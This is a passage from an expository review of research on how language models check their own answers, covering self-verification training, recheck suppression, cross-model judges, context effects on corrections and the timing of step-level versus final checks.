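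The verdict scores on the hardest problems are misleading. On the AIME, the accuracy of the smallest model's verdicts rose from 5% to 85%. But the model solved only 2.9% of those problems, so a verifier that rejected every answer could have been right up to 97% of the time.

The model also had to practise on its own current mistakes. When Liu and colleagues instead used solutions collected earlier from another trained model, the new model solved problems about as well but was much worse at judging its solutions.

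### Learning when to try again

RISE trains models to judge solutions as a separate task, though the models also checked their work more often while solving problems. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the check into the solution. Its model attempts a problem, judges the attempt, and tries again until its verdict is "correct".

Ma and colleagues first trained the model on a few thousand examples, each containing up to four attempts at a problem. The model had generated the wrong attempts, and each was followed by a check that caught the error. The last attempt was right. The model was trained to imitate the checks and the final attempt but not the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues then tried two versions of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only the last answer, giving 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The other gave 1 or −1 for every attempt and every verdict.

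Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score over seven maths benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.3% after the first stage, then to 62.4% with rewards for the final answer or 62.0% with rewards for every step. The large first gain is hard to attribute to checking, because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, and its developer's instruction-trained version scored 59.9%. A Llama model that already followed instructions gained almost nothing from the first stage, going from 36.6% to 36.7%, and then reached 40.3% with final-answer rewards and 38.2% with step rewards.

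Rewarding every verdict therefore isn't necessary for better final answers. It improved the accuracy of the verdicts more than the simpler reward did, but some correct verdicts don't change the final answer. The final answer depends mainly on whether the model notices its wrong attempts, and the simpler reward consistently improved this.

How the model checks its work also matters. Ma and colleagues found that existing models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again, even when told not to. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checks that re-solved the problem accepted 91% of right first answers but also 43% of wrong ones, while checks that examined the answer in another way accepted 83% and 32%. A model that re-solves the problem may repeat its mistake and accept the wrong answer because the two answers match. Ma and colleagues therefore trained their models to check without re-solving, although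 those checks were less accurate overall.

Their trained models made more attempts at harder problems, which supports the idea that a model can learn when more checking is worthwhile.

### Training only on verdicts

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) tested the boldest version of the argument, that a model can get better at solving problems without any reward for solving them. They trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models in the usual way, with rewards for right answers. A second copy also wrote answers, but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether those answers were right. It judged equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

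A third version alternated between the two kinds of training. After several steps of learning to solve problems, the model learned to judge the answers it had just produced. These are the averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens | Trained to judge: accuracy | Tokens | Alternating: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 | 22.7% |
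| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge solutions performed as well on average as models trained the usual way, to solve problems. They also wrote shorter responses, with the largest model using about a quarter as many tokens. But they did not match on every test. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.7% of the problems after learning to judge and 18.1% after learning to solve.

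The alternating scheme helped all three models, raising the smallest model's accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7%. Combining both objectives within each step worked less well and lowered the largest model's accuracy to 37.2%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, alternating was no better than training on verdicts alone. The extra judging also increases the compute needed for training.

The reverse effect was much weaker. As the smallest model learned to solve problems, it did not get better at judging its own solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues also had the models judge solutions from a different model. Learning to solve problems barely changed how well the smallest model did this, while the middle model got 4.6 points worse and the largest got 4.4 points better. Learning to judge improved the largest model by only 5.0 points. The asymmetry is clear in the smaller models, but there is little sign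 of it in the largest one on this test.

Chen, Wang and colleagues think that learning to judge solutions helps a model solve problems because the model learns to notice errors in its own reasoning and stops wasting tokens on empty checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, then asked a model that had learned to judge and one that had learned to solve to continue them. The model that had learned to judge recovered and reached the right answer considerably more often.

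Another explanation is that the two tasks overlap, which would make the result less surprising but just as useful. If models usually check an answer by solving the problem again, as Ma and colleagues found, then rewarding a correct verdict partly rewards a correct solution.

The main comparison also omits the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training added. Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same 7-billion-parameter model on 500 competition problems before any of this training. Chen, Wang and colleagues report 70.9% after training to solve problems and 74.7% after training to judge solutions. The two teams sampled, and perhaps graded, answers differently, but these scores suggest that the usual training may have been a weak baseline. All three models are small by current standards, and the tests cover only maths.

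### Most rechecks confirm earlier work

Another study from February 2026, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues), suggests that reasoning models already check too much. The study used GPT-5 to label each step in four models' reasoning on maths problems. GPT-5 first identified steps in which the model reflected on its own reasoning, which often made up a third or more of the total. It then divided these into rethinks, where the model changes its approach, and rechecks, where it tests a result it already has. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40–58% of reflective steps.

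Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks found no error and changed nothing. Long and colleagues see this as a sign of waste and developed a method to suppress rechecks that are unlikely to help:

1. They collect about 10,000 past rechecks from the model, and GPT-5 labels each one according to whether it corrected anything.
2. While the model works on a new problem, a small classifier detects when it is about to start a recheck.
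3. The system finds the 30 past rechecks with the most similar surrounding text.
4. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, the system inserts a sentence stating that the result "does not require further checking" and that the model should proceed.

The wording of the inserted sentence matters. When the sentence was only "No need to check", the model sometimes started another recheck, was interrupted again and got stuck in a loop.

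Long and colleagues compared this selective method with suppressing every recheck they detected, on five benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy without suppression | Suppress every recheck | Suppress selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6%, with 11.4% fewer tokens | 81.4%, with 8.6% fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2%, with 11.0% fewer tokens | 65.8%, with 7.8% fewer tokens |
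| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2%, with 12.7% fewer tokens | 83.5%, with 8.9% fewer tokens |

The selective method saved at most 16.8% on any benchmark, and it raised accuracy slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others. The abstract's higher figure, a saving of up to 20.3%, comes from suppressing every recheck on one benchmark. Suppressing every recheck lowered average accuracy in all three models, by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the few rechecks that catch errors evidently help.

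A good verifier would also confirm most results when most of the work is right. Suppose a model rechecks 100 results, of which 92 are right. A perfect check would confirm those 92, and a check that never notices an error would confirm all 100. The confirmation rate barely distinguishes the two. The important number is the share of wrong results that the model catches, which Long and colleagues did not measure.

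*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence because it compares every answer with the key. The study examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of the later reflections repeated the same answer or gave another correct one, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the repeated answers were wrong, so those reflections had failed to catch an error. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

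The models also reflected more on easier problems. This counts against the claim that a model can judge when a check is worthwhile, at least for models that learned to check without specific training. Ma and colleagues' models, which were trained to check, reflected more on harder problems.

Checking may still be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that contained between one and six successive answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on solutions with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often and 0.3 points from later corrections. Practice with checking seems to have improved the reasoning itself, as in the experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

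### Whether a written recheck affects the answer

A model can write "let me verify this" and then ignore what follows. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, developed a test for whether a step in the reasoning affects the final answer. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's probability for its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with the numbers in the earlier reasoning changed too:

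true-thinking score = ½ × (|effect with intact reasoning| + |effect with altered reasoning|)

The second measurement, made with the earlier reasoning altered, is essential for rechecks. If the earlier reasoning is right, the model can reach the answer without the recheck, so changing the recheck may have no effect even if the model was taking it into account. If the earlier reasoning has been altered, a correct recheck should pull the model back towards the right answer. Suppose changing the recheck lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.98 to 0.97 with the original reasoning and from 0.40 to 0.10 with the altered reasoning. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.01 and 0.30, which is 0.155.

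Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On competition maths, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were rechecks. Some rechecks were correct, yet the model still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers that came before the recheck.

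A model with a low score may still have tested the result internally before writing anything, because the method measures only the influence of the written step. Zhao and colleagues describe their score as a rough probe. But a low score does show that a correct written recheck doesn't guarantee that the model used it, which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer.

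The researchers also made a model use a recheck it had ignored. They compared the model's internal activity during steps that scored high and low for influence on the answer, and identified a pattern associated with the influential steps. Adding this pattern while the model processed an ignored recheck corrected the answer in up to 51% of cases. In those cases, the recheck already contained what the model needed to correct its answer.

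## How well models judge their own answers, and what an independent judge adds

A model that rechecks its work can catch a mistake, miss it or change a right answer to a wrong one. People who favour self-verification argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one, while those who favour a separate verifier reply that a model is likely to repeat its mistake when it checks. Both claims can be true, and how much each matters depends on the task, the judge and what information the judge has.

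### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what models gain from judging their own answers. A model writes many answers to each question and then judges every one. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in accuracy when answers count for more the better the model rates them:

gap = accuracy after weighting by the judgments − accuracy before

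The simplest weighting keeps the answers that pass and drops the rest. In one example, a model is asked how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. It writes five answers, and three give the correct amount, $10. When the model judges these answers, it accepts two of the correct ones and one wrong one. Accuracy rises from 3/5 among all the answers to 2/3 among those accepted, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

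The gap resembles the verifier gain, but it compares answers to the same question before averaging over questions. Suppose a judge gives 9 out of 10 to every answer to an easy question and 2 to every answer to a hard one. If a system accepts only answers with high scores, the verifier gain is positive, because the accepted answers are all to easy questions. But the gap is zero, because the judge gives all answers to the same question the same score.

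A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. If accuracy on a question rises from 60% to 70%, the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

In one study, researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. On maths problems, the models judged answers more dependably when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. Medium-sized and large models always gained from judging this way, while some gained nothing from simply labelling answers correct or incorrect. When simple labelling did work, though, it often produced the larger gain. With scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the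 computation used to train the model, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

They also had models judge each other. These are the gaps on GSM8K, in percentage points, for four sizes of Qwen-2 that reasoned and then gave a score:

| Size of the generator | Judge: 0.5 billion | Judge: 1.5 billion | Judge: 7 billion | Judge: 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
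| 1.5 billion | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7 billion | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72 billion | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Every model gained a little from judging its own answers, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained more than twice as much from the largest judge as from itself. All four models belong to one family, so the extra gain comes from the judge's ability, not a different background. The gain has limited practical use, since anyone who can run the 72-billion-parameter judge could have it answer the questions instead. The smallest judge made the largest model's answers worse.

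One model can also provide several judgments that partly differ. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three kinds of check by the 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 points for each check alone. But when they trained each model on the answers it had accepted and repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

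### Tasks that should be easy to check

Checking a 4×4 Sudoku solution is easier than finding one, because it only requires confirming that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4 once. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of these puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own judgments would have raised this to about 26%. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing, even though two of them had gained on maths. Song and colleagues suspect that training data contains plenty of examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudoku.

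A particular model may therefore be unable to check an answer even when checking is easier in principle than solving the task. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) argue that if a model works mostly by recalling similar text, the number of steps an algorithm would need for a task has little bearing on how hard the task is for the model.

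They tested GPT-4 on tasks where a program can check an answer with certainty:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The program works out the result.
- In graph colouring, the model colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The program looks at each connection.
- In planning, the model lists moves that lead from a starting arrangement to a goal. The program carries them out in order.

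GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in another call and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. This made its results worse on most of the tasks tested, mainly because GPT-4 rejected too many of its own correct answers.

When a sound program judged the answers instead of the model, results improved substantially in every task. The amount of detail in the program's feedback often made no difference. Most of the improvement remained even when the model received only the original prompt again, with no record of earlier attempts, as long as the program determined when to stop. In these tasks, the benefit came mainly from making more attempts and reliably recognising a good one. Feedback can matter more in other tasks, such as code translation, where compiler messages helped a model repair its mistakes.

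GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the experiment tested only prompting. RISE later showed that training can greatly improve a model's verdicts on its own maths. The 72-billion-parameter model's large Sudoku gap also counts against the strongest version of the argument, because that model did benefit from the task being easier to check. But a self-critique loop can do harm if the judge rejects good work, and this risk is easy to overlook because people usually worry about judges being too lenient.

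### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Checking the answer to a factual question, such as who wrote a certain book, seems to be little easier than answering it, because both require the same knowledge. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% correctly, yet none of the four model sizes gained as much as one point from judging its own answers.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that all eight models they trained on new facts learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained the models on sentences stating them. During training, they asked each model for the cure and also asked whether a proposed cure was right. With more training, most models could do both and the difference largely disappeared.

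They saw a similar pattern in current models by asking about subjects that people write about more or less often. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked about a proposed score, it accepted right ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model judges the two proposals separately, these are the possible results:

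| Verdicts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the right score | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% |
| Accepts only the wrong score | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |

This is much better than asking for the score directly. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, and the gap remained.

These results are consistent with the near-zero gap on trivia because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, while in the trivia test each model judged its own mistakes. A model's own mistake was probable enough for the model to generate, so it may be harder for that model to reject than a supplied one. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

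A model that verifies claims from memory may also approve information that is out of date. After a model had learned an invented fact, Davidson and colleagues trained it on a new version with a different answer. It then gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to verify, it accepted both answers. Current models showed a weaker form of this with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another top-ten song chosen at random.

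### Choosing among eight answers

A model may solve a problem in some of its attempts but fail to identify which attempts are correct. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested this on 86 AIME problems by sampling eight answers to each and having the model choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct answer on only 41.9%.

Jain calculates that the model recovered 36% of the improvement available from sampling. If the starting point is a single answer, accuracy was about 35% before selection, so self-selection added around seven points. A perfect judge would have added almost 13 more. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the improvement. Majority voting did not solve the problem because the answers were too varied.

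A stronger verifier from another model family raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with self-selection, while a weaker outside verifier lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, that is three more correct answers and two fewer, so both differences could easily be due to chance. The stronger verifier also differed from the generator in both family and ability. The result fits the Qwen-2 table, where a better judge helped and a worse one did harm within the same model family.

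Jain also reports that the shortfall grows as models improve. The stronger of the two generators did have the larger shortfall, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A better generator also finds right answers to more problems, which gives its judge more opportunities to choose badly.

### Judges from the same family and from others

Lu and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of self-verification with judging by other models. Their study covers 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic and logic puzzles to graduate-level science questions. The main comparison uses 21 models from four families, all of which had post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

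On average, the verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged other models in the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Self-verification produced almost no gain for the strongest families, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

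Post-training had a similar effect. It made the Qwen3 models far better at solving problems and better at judging other families' answers. But the post-trained models also accepted more of their own wrong answers than the corresponding base models did, and gained less from judging themselves.

To look for a cause, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions were for every pair among 12 models. They used a program to convert each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. The verifier gain also fell as similarity rose between models from different families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship. This supports choosing a judge that tends to solve problems differently from the generator.

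However, the comparison exaggerates the case for judges from other families, because it holds the judge fixed and changes whose answers it judges. A strong model's own answers are mostly accurate, which leaves little to improve, while many of the answers it judges from other families come from weaker models. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if models had no bias towards their own work.

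The false positive rates partly address this objection, because they don't automatically rise with the generator's accuracy. But strong models' mistakes can be harder for any judge to find, as the Qwen-2 table suggests. A developer usually has one generator and needs to choose a judge for it. To show what independence adds then, a study would have to keep the generator fixed and compare judges from the generator's family with equally capable judges from other families.

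### Whether earlier checks use up the benefit

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong reasoning models gain so little from judging themselves. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, leaving few mistakes for a separate check to find. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

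The pattern fits the explanation but can't establish it, because a count of phrases measures how often a model writes as if it were checking, not how often it catches an error. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections after a first answer changed nothing, and Zhao and colleagues found that some written rechecks had little influence on the final answer.

The four families also differ in many ways besides their use of these phrases. Qwen3 and DeepSeek are more accurate, which by itself leaves less room for improvement. They may also make mistakes that they can't detect even with repeated checks. In that case, a second check would fail because it misses the same mistakes as the first, not because the first had already found them all. A better test would suppress the checks in one model's solutions and measure whether a separate self-check then became more useful.

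The suggestion helps reconcile these results with those of Song and colleagues, who found that self-judgment became relatively more useful as models grew. They studied base models, mostly older ones, which had not learned to write long solutions full of rechecking. They also found the trend only in the relative gap, whereas Lu and colleagues measured absolute gains.

Verification helped most with school and competition maths, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must make a long list of simple conditions true at once. It helped less with general knowledge, specialist science questions and matrix multiplication. To check a matrix product, a model usually has to do the multiplication again, while checking a 3SAT solution only requires going through the list of conditions. Cross-family verification also helped more on tasks where the generators were already more accurate, but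 self-verification did not.

### A fresh session or a different model

When a separate model reviews a piece of work, it usually also starts with a clean context and can't see the conversation that produced the work. Either change could make the review better. Song Tae-Eun (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested the clean context alone. (This is a different Song from the one who measured the generation-verification gap.)

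Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Five errors were then added to each, 150 in all, and the same model reviewed the results in several ways. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers from other companies examined the same material. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low:

| Reviewer and what it could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
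|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with only the work | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with only the work | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

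Reviews in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than reviews in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. The fresh session had a clearer advantage over a second review in the original session, which lowered precision and scored 6.9 points below the fresh session. Even this comparison is confounded by language, because Claude wrote its reviews in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the original ones.

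The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the original session 25.7%. In the second run, the original session scored higher. Song Tae-Eun later excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, which made it impossible to confirm that they were the model's own reviews. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant.

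Using a different model had a clearer effect when the system combined two reviews. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). Reviews by the same model also overlapped more than reviews by different models.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. On the 145 errors for which the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. These results, like those of Jain's experiment, therefore don't separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of its independence.

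Song Tae-Eun also describes several weaknesses in the data:

- The two Claude reviews in the main comparison include the best of three runs. Single runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all the combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% and Claude pairs 30.0–42.7%.
- The records of the Claude reviews are transcriptions, without the model's original output.
- A program decided whether a review had found an error, partly by comparing words with a Korean description. It may have given too little credit to reviews in English, and it could count a comment on the right line even if the comment was about something else.
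- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and no record shows which folder it had access to. Nothing in its reviews suggests that it saw the list of errors.

The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work. Claude was better than GPT-5.4 at reviewing Claude's code, with an F1 of 40.7% compared with 37.2%, but much worse at reviewing Claude's tutorials, with 24.5% compared with 42.1%.

### Different models can miss the same errors

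Two reviewers help most when they miss different things. In the main comparison, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. If finding an error had been independent for the two models, they would have found about 96 between them:

150 × (1 − 94/150 × 86/150) ≈ 96

They actually found 85, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often both models miss an error. This doesn't show that the models share a specific bias, since some errors are probably harder for every reviewer.

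The evidence of shared errors is stronger for multiple-choice questions. Song Tae-Eun cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guesses among three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. A model from another company may therefore not be an independent judge, and the most capable one available may make similar mistakes.

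### Mistakes that stay in the context

A fresh session may matter more for correcting an answer than for judging it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before writing their own. Accuracy was usually lower than when the models saw only the problem, an effect the paper calls contextual drag. On competition maths, the drop was around 10–20 points for most of the open-weight models.

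The size of the drop varied widely between models. On one set of AIME problems, a single wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the average effect on ordinary problems is probably smaller.

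The wrong solutions influenced how the models reasoned as well as how often they succeeded. In the Game of 24, each answer can be drawn as a tree showing which numbers the model combines and in what order. The difference between two answers is then the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, the models' new answers were closer to the wrong solutions they had just seen than were answers written without seeing those solutions.

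Telling the model that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect, and in many cases the effect remained even when the model itself had correctly judged the solution wrong. Among responses in which the model had recognised the mistake, Cheng and colleagues found that some models from Nvidia's Nemotron family did at least as well as they did without the wrong solution, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. A good judge is therefore not enough if the mistake is still in the generator's context when it writes the correction. Systems that delete the faulty text, as DTV does, avoid part of this problem.

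When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell over successive rounds, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers improved. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to start again from the original problem whenever it found an error. This training raised its accuracy on the AIME set from 17.5% to 40.6% when it was shown a wrong solution. That was still below the 51.9% it scored before the training when it was shown no solution. The trained model also made less use of correct solutions.

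### What the same model can find with more evidence

Often no stronger model is available to act as judge. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked in *VeriHarness* how much a model could improve its own work with better ways to check it. The tasks are to produce reports, spreadsheets and other documents from a collection of files. The model first makes ten attempts at a task. When Claude Opus 4.8 did this on one benchmark, its attempts disagreed on about half of the claims examined. At least one attempt was right in 74% of these disagreements, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

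VeriHarness uses the same model in separate contexts to check the attempts:

1. **Resolve disagreements.** One context looks for evidence that could settle the disputed claims. If two attempts report revenue of 100 million and a third reports 120 million, it may find that the first two used a draft and the third used the final accounts.
2. **Challenge agreement.** Another context looks for errors that all the attempts share. It may find that every attempt gave the revenue in dollars when the accounts are in euros.
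3. **Choose and revise.** A further context reads the evidence, selects the best attempt and decides what to change.

The judge gets no help from a stronger model, but it has advantages the generator lacked. It can compare attempts, focus on one claim at a time and look for evidence to settle a specific doubt. It also has a library of checks, such as confirming that a growth rate covers the years in its label. People wrote the library used in the main experiment, so some of the judge's knowledge came from outside the model.

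These are the average scores on five benchmarks:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Model can also examine the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Judging the attempts just by reading them added almost nothing for Gemini and one point for Claude. Access to the files produced about half of VeriHarness's improvement in selection, and the organised checks produced the rest. This suggests that self-verification works better when the model has something new to examine than when it only reconsiders what it wrote. Anthropic's evaluator had a similar advantage, since it used the running application instead of just reading the code. But VeriHarness achieved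 less than a third of the gain possible from a perfect choice among the same attempts.

Most of the remaining difficulty comes from errors that the attempts share. On the benchmark examined in detail, 34% of the claims on which all ten Claude attempts agreed were wrong. VeriHarness's selected answer scored 6.1 points above the average attempt on tasks where the attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 points above where they agreed. In about 70% of the shared errors that the challenger failed to catch, it checked a correct earlier result and missed the mistake in a later step.

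Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model add to its library of checks after seeing which answers a grader had marked wrong. With the expanded library, the model scored higher on new tasks than it did with the library people had written, by 6.8 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. On both benchmarks, the model added a warning not to treat a calculation as confirmed just because repeating it gave the same answer.

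## When an early check beats a check at the end

A developer with a good verifier still has to decide when to use it, and simple arithmetic favours using it early. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right about 60% of the time. A system that checks only the finished answer, and starts again after every failure, needs 1.67 attempts on average, or 16.7 steps. A system that checks each step and rewrites it until it passes needs about 10.5. For n steps with accuracy p:

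steps written with a check at the end = n / pⁿ

steps written with a check after each step = n / p

The ratio between the two grows exponentially with length. These formulas assume perfect checks, but the same pattern appears when a check misses some errors. Say that a step check passes all the right steps and a fifth of the wrong ones. Of 100 drafts of a step, it passes 95 right ones and 1 wrong one, so an accepted step is right 99% of the time and ten in a row are right about 90% of the time. The last two columns compare this with a final check that passes a fifth of wrong answers:

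| Length of task | Steps written, perfect end check | Steps written, perfect step checks | Accepted answers right, imperfect step checks | Accepted answers right, imperfect end check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 16.7 | 10.5 | 90% | 88% |
| 20 steps | 55.8 | 21.1 | 81% | 74% |
| 50 steps | 650 | 52.6 | 59% | 29% |
| 100 steps | 16,890 | 105 | 35% | 3% |

At ten steps, the imperfect checks are about equally accurate, and the early check mainly saves work. At 100 steps, neither is good enough alone. Adding a perfect final check to the imperfect step checks gives a right answer to the ten-step task every time, in about 11.6 steps.

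The calculation leaves out the compute used for checking. Even if the final check used none, step checks would save compute on the ten-step task only if each used less than about 59% of the compute needed to write a step. The calculation also assumes that the verifier can judge a step without seeing what follows, and that a system with a final check has to start over when the check fails. A system that can repair a finished answer may need far fewer than 16.7 steps.

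### A theorem about checking prefixes

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, drops the assumption that errors are independent. A prefix is the text written so far, and its drift is its distance from the corresponding part of a reference answer. Drift makes further errors more likely. If an output counts as acceptable when its total distance from the reference stays within a tolerance, then:

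P(acceptable) ≤ γ(L) × e^(−εL)

L is the length in tokens. ε is the minimum chance at each step that the next token alone takes the output outside the tolerance. γ(L) lies between 0 and 1 and falls as drift raises the risk of further errors.

The theorem on verification then adds an oracle, an idealised verifier that checks the prefix, replaces a faulty prefix with a drift-free one, and never makes a prefix worse. Less drift at each step adds less risk, so γ(L) is at least as large with the oracle as without it.

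This raises a ceiling on the success rate, but not necessarily the rate itself, which could be anywhere below the ceiling. For an output of 100 tokens with ε = 0.01, the second factor is 0.37, so an oracle that raises γ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 18% to 33%. The theorem also assumes that later text never brings an output closer to the reference, which is false if the model corrects an earlier mistake.

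Majumdar is more informative about where such an oracle could exist. For each pair of tokens in a text, the paper measures how much knowing one helps predict the other when the rest of the text is known. In code, the strong dependencies are mostly between nearby tokens, so checking the prefix can find many faults close to where they occur. In a poem, whether a word suits the rhyme scheme and theme depends on lines not yet written, so checking the prefix can't settle it.

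The contrast is sensible but too simple. Decoding Time Verification sometimes had to go back well before the line with the compiler error, and most of the translations it got to compile still behaved wrongly. Omissions are also hard to catch early in any kind of text, because the model may still write the missing part. Anthropic's single check at the end of a build could find unfinished features because it ran after the model had finished writing.

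### Planted errors in a chain of four agents

The most striking experimental result in favour of early checks comes from Singh and Pawar's *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). They built a chain of four agents that answers questions about company accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer uses these to write a report of 300–500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Each agent receives only the text from the one before.

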